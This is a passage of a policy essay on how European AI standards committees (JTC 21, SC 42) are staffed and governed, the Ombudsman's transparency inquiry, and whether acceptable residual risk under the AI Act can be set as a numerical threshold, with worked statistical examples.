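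On this view, a union that helps JTC 21 write a better procedure may end up endorsing a decision that it should be negotiating with the employer instead. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit* calls for unions to negotiate how employers deploy AI, and for a separate EU law on algorithms at work. In bargaining, unlike on the standards committee, an employer usually needs the workers' agreement to conclude a deal. Bargaining would do less for the 1,000 rejected applicants, unless the union chose to bargain for people who may never become its members.

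## Whether the standards committees are balanced and open

JTC 21 is writing the procedure that the screening tool's maker will use to judge the tool's residual risk, so it matters who sits on the committee. Critics say business has most of the seats. The European Commission cites a survey that suggests otherwise, and the committee's confidentiality rules make it hard for outsiders to check who is right.

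### How a person joins JTC 21

Most experts join through a national standards body. An engineer in Germany, for example, would join DIN and ask to take part in its work for JTC 21. Members have to pay the national body a fee, Camille Dornier explained in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory. Dornier followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC. The four recognised stakeholder organisations and a few other groups, such as Equinet, send their own experts.

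A company can join the national body of every country in which it has a branch. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who worked on standards for a long time, pointed out that a small German firm might send someone to DIN, whereas Google can send people to the national bodies of several countries. Some of the investigators' sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where they have no office.

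Nonprofits can use the national route too. When JTC 21 met in Copenhagen in November 2025, with about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, representatives of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, attended as members of national delegations, ETUC reported. But an expert from another nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. According to the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness) Annexes survey results* (2024), 8 of the 14 member states that replied had no office or contact person for small firms, societal groups or academics who wanted to take part in national standards work.

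### Who drafts and who votes

JTC 21's working groups draft the standards and try to reach consensus. Their members represent themselves and their employers, not countries. A few people do most of the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

According to Shrishak, drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and shape the standard from the outset. A company that already sets its own acceptable level of risk could submit its procedure for doing so, while a group that represents job applicants would probably have nothing comparable.

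In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC narrowed participation further. It asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments, according to ETUC. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan meant to take their concerns into account. The measure was a reasonable way to speed up the work, but already active experts tend to be those whose employers can spare them.

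Only national standards bodies vote on a draft. Each body's *mirror committee* agrees on a national position, which the head of the delegation has to follow. To pass the public enquiry, a draft needs the votes of enough national bodies, and their countries must contain a large enough share of the population. Germany and Malta count equally towards the number of bodies, but Germany counts for roughly 150 times as much towards the population share. A company with influence in several small countries might therefore help to block a draft by reducing the number of bodies in favour, but it couldn't get one approved without some of the large countries.

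The mirror committees are not obviously more balanced than JTC 21 itself. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at three countries whose standards bodies publish their members:

| Mirror committee | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI, still a member after Brexit) | More than half | 2 of 89 members |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | Fewer organisations than there are branches of Philips |

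The investigators also found that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. Delegates must keep to the national position, which limits what they can do with that role. But one JTC 21 expert said that a delegate's real influence comes from how they present the position, and that someone can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

### SC 42

The international committee, SC 42, works in much the same way. Experts join through national bodies, working groups draft the standards, and each participating country has one vote, regardless of population. The recognised stakeholder organisations have no automatic right to attend.

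When Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. People who had sat on both committees described SC 42 as almost entirely big technology companies. The only participation figures the investigators could find were from a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and NGOs 3%. Distance is another barrier. SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, and none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter managed to attend.

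SC 42's standards can become European standards, because CEN and CENELEC adopt many international ones. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC standards. The committee's public dashboard listed an editor for seven of the international texts, and six of the seven editors worked for companies.

The ISO and IEC definition of risk was the most important thing Europe might have inherited. An expert who sat on both committees told the investigators that it would have let companies balance profit against human rights, and that nobody in SC 42 challenged this until JTC 21 considered the definition for use in regulation. The same expert said large US technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to become the AI Act's quality management standard. The push failed, and JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line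 and depart from it where necessary, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. So large companies can influence where the drafting starts and how long it takes, but they don't always get the result they want.

### Two headcounts

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who appeared to take part in JTC 21, mostly by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The investigators put their results to the European Commission, which conceded in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still in the majority.

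On 14 March 2025, the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. ETUC, which leads the task group, reported 146 replies from 195 eligible people and warned that it couldn't guarantee that the sample was representative.

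| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's survey |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 143 found online | 146 who replied, of 195 eligible |
| Basis for classifying them | Employer, mostly from online profiles | Participants' own answers |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | No separate figure in the Commission's reply |
| Academia | 16%, including think tanks | Part of a combined majority |
| Civil society | 9% | Part of a combined majority |
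| Others | 20% in no named category | Public authorities and independents, part of the same majority |

The seemingly contradictory counts could both be right, mainly because they classify people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, but a self-employed consultant could truthfully tick "independent" on a questionnaire even if most of her income came from Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory had 78 people on the business side and 65 on the other, if everyone outside its named categories belongs on the other side. Moving just 7 of the 24 consultants across would reverse the result, leaving 71 on the business side and 72 on the other.

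"Civil society" is an equally loose term. ETUC's report on the Copenhagen meeting lists SBS among the civil society representatives, although SBS speaks for small firms.

The 49 people who didn't reply could give business a majority. If 74 of the 146 respondents, just over half, chose one of the non-industry groups, business would need only 26 of the missing 49 to have a majority of the 195. People who are committed to inclusiveness may also have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in its own method, but some is likely, because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a good reason to list JTC 21 on their LinkedIn profiles.

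Neither count shows that "Big Tech" has most of the seats. Kroet (2025) covered the investigation under the headline *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, but more than half of the 54 corporate representatives were European. Nearly a quarter came from US firms, or about 13 people, as many as civil society had. The better evidence about the largest companies is that each had several representatives, including four current employees at Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each, while most European firms had one.

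A full breakdown of the survey would clear up much of this. ETUC refers readers to a summary on JTC 21's website, while the Commission says the results and the task group's proposals for improving inclusiveness are on an online platform that requires a personal login. The Commission's reply gives only a combined total for the four groups, so it doesn't show whether the majority depends on civil society or on independents.

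### Names, minutes and drafts

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. The list on their internal platform shows which national body appointed each person but not who employs them. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, and in meetings participants hear only a speaker's name and country.

The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that they received in the committee and that isn't in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the ban without these limits. Many private meetings have a similar rule, which encourages people to speak freely. But at least one participant told the investigators that the rules prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

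Minutes and working documents are also closed to the public. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work. In January 2025, the Commission cited personal data and copyright as the reasons, and added that anyone interested could register with their national body and ask to take part. A rejected applicant who wants to know how the committee discussed acceptable risk would therefore have to pay a fee and join a technical committee.

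In August 2025 the Commission refused a request for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafts prEN 18228, because it did not receive them directly or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. Yet five officials in the AI Office unit that follows the work can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC store the committee's documents. That access may not count in law as holding the documents, but it clearly lets the Commission read more than it can be made to disclose.

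A draft becomes public at the enquiry stage, but copies can be expensive. DIN, for example, charges more than 170 euros for prEN 18228. Standards bodies resist giving documents away partly because sales help fund their work.

JTC 21 has been more open than most standards committees. It has a public website and a LinkedIn group, and the inclusiveness newsletter had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. In 2024 Sebastian Hallensleben, then its chair, published a dashboard of its projects, which he called highly unusual for a standardisation committee. These sources show what the committee is working on, but not who argued for what.

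### Two rulings by the Court of Justice

The critics' legal argument depends on two judgments of the EU's highest court. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and its stone supplier, the Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it, and that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring".

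Two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people are entitled to free access to the law that governs them.

The Commission accepts both rulings but reads the second narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On this reading, anyone should have been able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026, but the risk management standard stays under the old rules until it is cited. Applicants would gain the right to read the final rules on acceptable risk free of charge only after the last chance to comment on them had passed.

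The Court did not decide whether this is correct. The European Ombudsman noted in April 2026 that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission's reading fits the case before the Court, which concerned finished standards. But the Court's reason for its ruling was that private bodies here write law, and that reason seems to apply, at least to some extent, to the records of how they wrote it.

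### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025, and she opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. The group wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and name their clients
- open the minutes and working documents to the public
- improve the balance of interests on the committee.

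Its model was the set of rules for the Commission's *expert groups*, the panels that advise it on policy and legislation.

The Commission had told the group in January that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that this was difficult to reconcile with the Court's case law. She also pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Setting the acceptable level of residual risk is clearly one of these broader choices. She put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of the members' employers.

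In its reply, the Commission acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers. But it rejected applying the rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because members of those groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify leaving them undisclosed, since a company could state whom it represents and keep its seat.

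Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026. She praised the Commission's detailed answers and its efforts on inclusiveness, but found that transparency still needed attention. Her staff asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

She closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the standards meaningfully before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. The summary mentions a series of suggestions but doesn't list them. Two days later her office announced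 the outcome in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), whose title doesn't mention the finding of no maladministration.

The Ombudsman's finding clears the Commission of poor administration but doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced. She could judge only the Commission's administration, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission.

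New legislation might make the standards committees more balanced and open. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new requirements on transparency and inclusivity among the proposal's main elements. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, so it will probably come too late for the first edition of the risk management standard, due in March 2027.

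### The defence of industry's role

The Commission argues that companies should have a central role in writing standards because they will be the main users and because turning a legal requirement into a specification takes technical skill. This argument is convincing for much of what a standard contains, such as how to test a model, but less so for the acceptable level of risk.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) concluded from interviews with experts that neither the AI Act nor the standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions in the Act's requirements. This has held so far for Article 9(5), because prEN 18228 leaves the provider to decide what residual risk is acceptable.

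Consensus is supposed to protect smaller participants from simply being outvoted. Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews suggest one way it can fail. An expert with long experience of AI standards recalled people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like agreement until it emerged that they "all have the same line manager". Dornier had also seen an expert representing one country defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country.

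These accounts come from a little over ten people, some of them anonymous, chosen and interviewed by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. They show that this happens but don't establish how often. Hallensleben's account is stronger evidence because he had no obvious reason to criticise his own committee. He said that large companies typically have more resources than nonprofits, even when the nonprofits mobilise everything they can, and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. However, some civil society participants said that their work in the drafting groups was making a positive difference.

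National votes provide a check on what the drafters agree to. In October 2025 the working group unanimously approved the quality management draft, prEN 18286, but three months later the national bodies failed to pass it. The result doesn't show whether the countries that withheld support wanted stricter or looser rules.

The Commission's review is the last safeguard. Officials listed so many improvements to the draft on cybersecurity that the drafters had to rewrite it comprehensively. The Commission has also stopped relying on outside reviewers for AI standards. For earlier standards it used the consultancy EY, which works for several companies in the industry and has people on JTC 21. But the review helps least with choices that the Act leaves open, such as the acceptable level of residual risk, where the committee's membership matters most.

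Companies may have kept an acceptable level of risk out of prEN 18228 because that suited them, but other explanations fit just as well. A standard that describes a process rather than a result does suit companies, and Hallensleben conceded that such standards make it harder to enforce an outcome. However, ISO 14971 also leaves the level to manufacturers, the Commission never asked JTC 21 to set one, and a committee made up entirely of trade unionists might also have struggled to agree on how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

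### What disclosure would settle the dispute

JTC 21 could settle the argument about numbers by publishing how many experts each employer has on each working group, with consultants listed under the clients who pay for their time. No individuals would be named, which would address most of the concern about personal data. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) mentions a related plan by the committee's task group for performance indicators of how inclusive each working group is. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM all take part in the French and British mirror committees, whose membership is public, which suggests that companies would tolerate more openness.

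Outsiders would learn more from attendance records than from membership lists. If a working group has sixty members but the same eight people come to every meeting, the employers of those eight matter most. Each country's vote at the enquiry, and the reasons it gave, would show whether national bodies had asked for stronger protection or a lighter burden.

The most useful record on residual risk would be the log of comments on clause 4.4, which covers the criteria for acceptable risk, and on the scope change that dropped the methods for judging whether safeguards are enough. The log would need to include who asked for each change and how the editors responded. The critics would have a strong case if a handful of large companies had asked to drop the methods, regardless of the committee's makeup, but they would need a different explanation if the request came from consumer groups or from officials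 worried about misreading the Act.

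## Whether the acceptable level can be a number

Even a balanced committee would have to decide whether to put a number in its standard. The AI Act already calls for one kind of number, the "probabilistic thresholds" for testing under Article 9(8). For the screening tool, the threshold could be that it wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified applicants.

A test threshold limits the tool's error rate, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of harm. At an error rate of 5%, the tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year if 20,000 qualified people apply and 10,000 if 200,000 apply, yet it passes the same test in both cases. The error rate also doesn't show whether a recruiter later corrects the mistake, and the test applications may be easier to judge than the ones employers receive.

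A limit on harm might be that no more than 500 qualified people a year lose an interview because of the tool. The company could then calculate the highest error rate that would meet this limit, given how many people apply and how many mistakes recruiters catch. Article 9(8) doesn't require anyone to start from such a limit, so a provider that expects its tool to have an error rate of 4.8% can set the threshold at 5%.

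### The case for a number

Anyone with the data can check whether a tool meets a numerical limit, whereas two honest inspectors could disagree about whether its errors are "minimal". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that separate evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

A shared number also lets people compare companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from April 2026, when two new models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. OpenAI rated its model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it required no response to the stronger result.

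People can also debate a number in public. Suppose an authority proposed that hiring tools may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. The screening tool, at 5%, would have to leave the market, and employers might go back to human recruiters, who wrongly reject 7.5%. A critic could use these figures to show that the proposal would lead to more wrongful rejections. That would be much harder to show if the rule demanded only "adequate accuracy", because the critic would have no proposed limit to compare with the error rates.

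*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) agrees that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse a bad result, but points out that the limit also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. If the estimate is largely guesswork, the limit may reassure people without protecting them.

A number can also hide value choices. A limit of 2% looks technical, and readers may not notice that someone decided to count all wrongful rejections equally and to ignore unqualified applicants whom the tool treated rudely or unfairly.

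### How many tests it takes

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p*. The probability that *n* independent tests produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n* for small rates. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and showing the same rate takes roughly 47,000 tests.

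The tests have to be independent and resemble real use. A hundred reworded versions of each of 300 CVs are not 30,000 independent tests, and testing the tool on applications for office jobs reveals little about how it treats people applying to be drivers. Strictly speaking, the company also has to restart the count of tests whenever it changes the model.

For the screening tool, someone must also establish which test applicants are qualified. At six minutes each, 30,000 applications would take 3,000 hours to assess. The assessors will make mistakes too, and if they misjudge one applicant in a hundred, the test can't reliably detect an error rate of one in 10,000.

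A limit of 2% is far easier to support, since 150 tests without an error are enough. But the tool's real error rate is 5%, so it has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing all 150. A more realistic result would be 50 errors among 1,000 qualified test applicants. The 95% upper bound on the error rate would then be about 6.3%, so the company couldn't claim with that confidence that the rate is below 6%, let alone 5%.

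The difficulty grows when the company looks at one group of applicants. If people with a certain disability make up 2% of the data, a test with 1,000 qualified applicants includes about 20 of them. Even if the tool makes no mistakes on these 20, the upper bound on its error rate for the group is 14%, so it could still be turning away one in eight qualified people with that disability.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Qualified applicants needed to find that many from a 2% group |
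|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 7,500 |
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 million |

Only 20,000 qualified people apply through the tool each year, so gathering 1.5 million would take 75 years. The company could shorten this by seeking out members of the group for its test, if it is willing to collect data on who belongs to the group.

An ordinary company can therefore verify a limit of a few percent, even for a fairly small group. A provider that claims an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for every group is probably relying on assumptions as well as tests.

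### A certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify a neural network against a numeric limit without examining its inner workings. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of variations, ε, that the system must cope with, such as glare on a camera lens or typing errors in a text. The developer would then test the system, which would pass if the upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than δ.

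The proposal's best feature is its separation of the value judgment from the measurement. Levy and Perl insist that developers must not choose δ and want public deliberation to settle it, though they leave open how that should work. They are less strict about ε, which regulators and developers would define together, so a developer could make the test easier by arguing for a narrower range of variations.

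For a camera system that detects pedestrians, the measurement would go like this:

1. The developer takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, it records how much confidence the network has in its highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
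4. It repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The bell curve lets the developer estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test. This greatly reduces the testing needed, but the estimate depends on the far end of the curve, where the developer has the least data to confirm its shape.

Levy and Perl cite earlier work and report no new experiment. In that work, the method came within 1% of exact calculations on small networks for preventing aircraft collisions, and took under 16 minutes where the exact method took hours. On language models given text with random typing errors, it came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. But the scores often failed the bell-curve check, so the method couldn't provide a formal guarantee. The paper's main example, an emergency braking system for cars, is illustrative and has no measured results.

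In that example, δ is one failure in a billion hours, a figure taken from aviation. The margin of error in step 4 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a hundred times as many samples for a margin ten times smaller. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the sample size is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about two billion billion pictures. The method looks much more practical for limits of a few percent.

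The certificate would also leave out most of what matters in hiring. Because it starts from inputs the network already gets right, it could show whether a successful applicant would still succeed after a typing error, but it wouldn't identify the 1,000 qualified people the tool rejects. Levy and Perl exclude fairness from the certificate's scope, so a certified tool could still reject one group far more often than another.

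### Which probability, and how severe

Anyone setting a limit on probability must first decide which event it covers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that harm may be unlikely in a single interaction with an AI system but very likely to affect somebody within a year.

The same screening tool can be described by several different risk figures. If it has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified person each time she applies, and she sends thirty applications to employers that all use it, her risk depends on how its errors are related. If the errors are independent, she has a 79% chance of at least one wrongful rejection but practically no chance of thirty. If the tool gives her the same result every time, she has a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected by all thirty employers. Across all applicants, the tool is practically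 certain to wrongly reject somebody this year.

Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when a provider picks the interpretation that suits it. A provider could also collect very little data, observe no failures and report a probability of zero. An authority could prevent this by asking for the upper bound, since ten tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring estimates under several interpretations. For the screening tool, this would take little extra work because the company could calculate them all from the same test.

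Severity is harder to express as a number because it has no common unit. Money works as a measure of lost property but poorly for harm to free expression, and the Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment for the Act that it couldn't express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes award money for such harm. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a person 400 euros for unlawfully transferring his data outside the EU. But the award compensated him for a past transfer and doesn't imply that future unlawful transfers are acceptable at that price.

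Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another. A ranking can show that losing thirty applications is worse than losing one, but not how many people a tool may harm in this way, so it only partly settles what Article 9(5) requires.

An evaluator can consider how bad a harm is before asking how likely it is, so that a low probability doesn't hide a terrible harm. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies this "severity-first" approach. The approach fits the Act's bans well, because legislators prohibited some uses without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. It helps less with residual risk in systems that legislators allowed, where it would mainly mean giving the worst harms the strictest limits and the most testing.

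### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A company can't measure the risk of catastrophic harm by running thousands of tests and counting the failures, so frontier companies mostly use capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues contrast these with *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might require that releasing a model not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

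The same capability can pose very different risks. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is more dangerous if many criminals can use it, and less dangerous if hospitals repair the flaws quickly. A risk threshold accounts for these conditions, but someone has to estimate them, whereas a company can test capability in its own laboratory. Koessler and colleagues also discuss *compute thresholds*, based on the computation used to train a model. Compute is the easiest to measure but the least directly related to actual harm, so these thresholds suit only an initial decision about which models to examine.

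Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds are better in principle, but that risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

Other industries' limits offer a regulator limited help in choosing a number. The nuclear and workplace limits described earlier are broadly similar for the death of one person. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable likelihoods ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A regulator that copies an existing figure could therefore choose between limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

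The result also depends on what the limit covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. An AI regulator that set separate limits for cyberattacks and biological attacks would likewise have to check their total.

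Many AI companies count only *marginal risk*, the risk their model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. If the baseline includes rivals' models, the added risk may look tiny. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

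Multiplying severity by probability is even harder to apply to human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that the severity of extinction appears to be infinite, and an infinite severity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. No system with even a negligible chance of causing extinction could pass. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the probability alone, but it would still need an estimate of it.

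### How far apart the estimates are

Researchers have begun to build models that produce such estimates. The nonprofit SaferAI set out one method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Researchers choose a scenario, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, and estimate the damage it would cause each year without AI. They do this by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts, the probability of success and the damage per success. Experts then give a range for how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve certain test problems. A computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

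*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to provide estimates for one scenario. To scale up the estimates, the researchers also had a language model play five experts and used its answers in all nine scenarios.

In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The two groups' estimates of the probabilities of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the other's, its total is an eighth of the other's.

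In the models, AI increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Risk seemed to fall in the other two, partly because the simulated experts had given narrower ranges than the original data supported. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagreed. That seems a good use of rough numbers, because two people who both call a risk "moderate" may never discover that one means ten attacks a year and the other a thousand.

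More sophisticated mathematics won't necessarily narrow the gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a model of linked probabilities that updates its estimates when new evidence arrives. Where data are sparse, analysts could give more weight to more confident experts. But Murray and colleagues found that experts varied greatly in whether they reported more uncertainty when their estimates were further from the group's average, so confidence may be a poor guide to whom to trust.

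In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They based this on total cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, but that total could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the estimate is proportional to the total, this uncertainty alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the estimate leaves out any help AI gives to defenders.

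Even such a rough estimate might settle a decision if its whole range is on one side of the limit. Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate with the billion-dollar damage threshold in California's law, and every value in their range is far higher. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because California's figure concerns a single incident and theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Also, no legislature has decided that a billion dollars of added cybercrime a year would be acceptable.

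The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. At its lowest level, a company would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 3% and 56%. The threshold soon became outdated, because OpenAI's Astra models were breaking into a harder network by December 2026.

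For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet defend a numerical limit. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is no record to check a model against, and no standard test covers every stage from planning to release. They do specify the missing measurements, which is more useful than making up a limit.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods from nuclear power don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor may fail and estimate each one, but a general-purpose model can fail or help an attacker in ways nobody listed. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and finds no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, even though the EU Code of Practice requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods.

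Estimates of the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster differ most of all. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. Language models gave an average of 10.2%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models may agree more closely because they share the same errors, since they learn from much of the same text. A regulator would struggle to apply an annual limit of one in a million if experts couldn't agree whether the risk was nearer zero or 70%.

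### What a number can mean for discrimination and dignity

Discrimination is easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe because it produces more data. In the screening example, the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants with career gaps and 3.75% of other qualified applicants. An authority could require the two rates to be within one percentage point of each other, and anyone with the test data could check whether they are.

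The company could meet that limit by treating the other applicants worse. If it raised their wrongful rejection rate to 10%, the difference would disappear, but the number of wrongful rejections would rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year. A limit on the difference therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the rates themselves. Even equal rates would not justify considering career gaps.

Dignity is harder to measure. The applicant with an employment gap from cancer treatment may feel humiliated when a machine marks her down for it, whether or not it does the same to anyone else. The company could count complaints, or the share of rejected applicants who get an explanation from a person, but a low number of complaints may only mean that people didn't know what had happened to them. JTC 21's draft sensibly allows providers to describe severity in words.

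For these harms, a number works better as a trigger for investigation than as a limit below which the harm is acceptable. If one group's error rate is more than one and a half times another's, for example, the company might have to stop, find the cause, and justify or remove it. A ratio below that level would not entitle the company to claim that the remaining errors were fair. This would preserve most of the value of measurement without implying that some discrimination is allowed.

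### A public limit with technical thresholds derived from it

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of threshold. A regulator or company would first set a limit on harm, then model how a system could cause that harm to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. In day-to-day decisions, the company would rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold, which it can test systems against.

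The same design could work for hiring. Suppose an authority decides, after public consultation, that tools may wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants, and requires 95% confidence that a tool meets this limit. A company that tests its tool on 300 qualified applicants could wrongly reject only one. If it tests 3,000, it could wrongly reject about 47, or 1.6%. The technical threshold is stricter than the public limit because a tool might do well on a test by luck, and it loosens as the company tests more applicants. Companies would have a reason to test more, and the authority wouldn't have to prescribe how they built their tools.

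For catastrophic risks, deriving the technical threshold from the public limit is much less certain. In a hypothetical example, a government decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that ten groups will attempt such an attack each year, and that the model would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. Without safeguards, the model would add a risk of about 19 in 10,000, so to meet the limit, the safeguards would have to deny its help to about 95% of the groups. That share would be 47% if there were only one group and 99.5% if there were a hundred.

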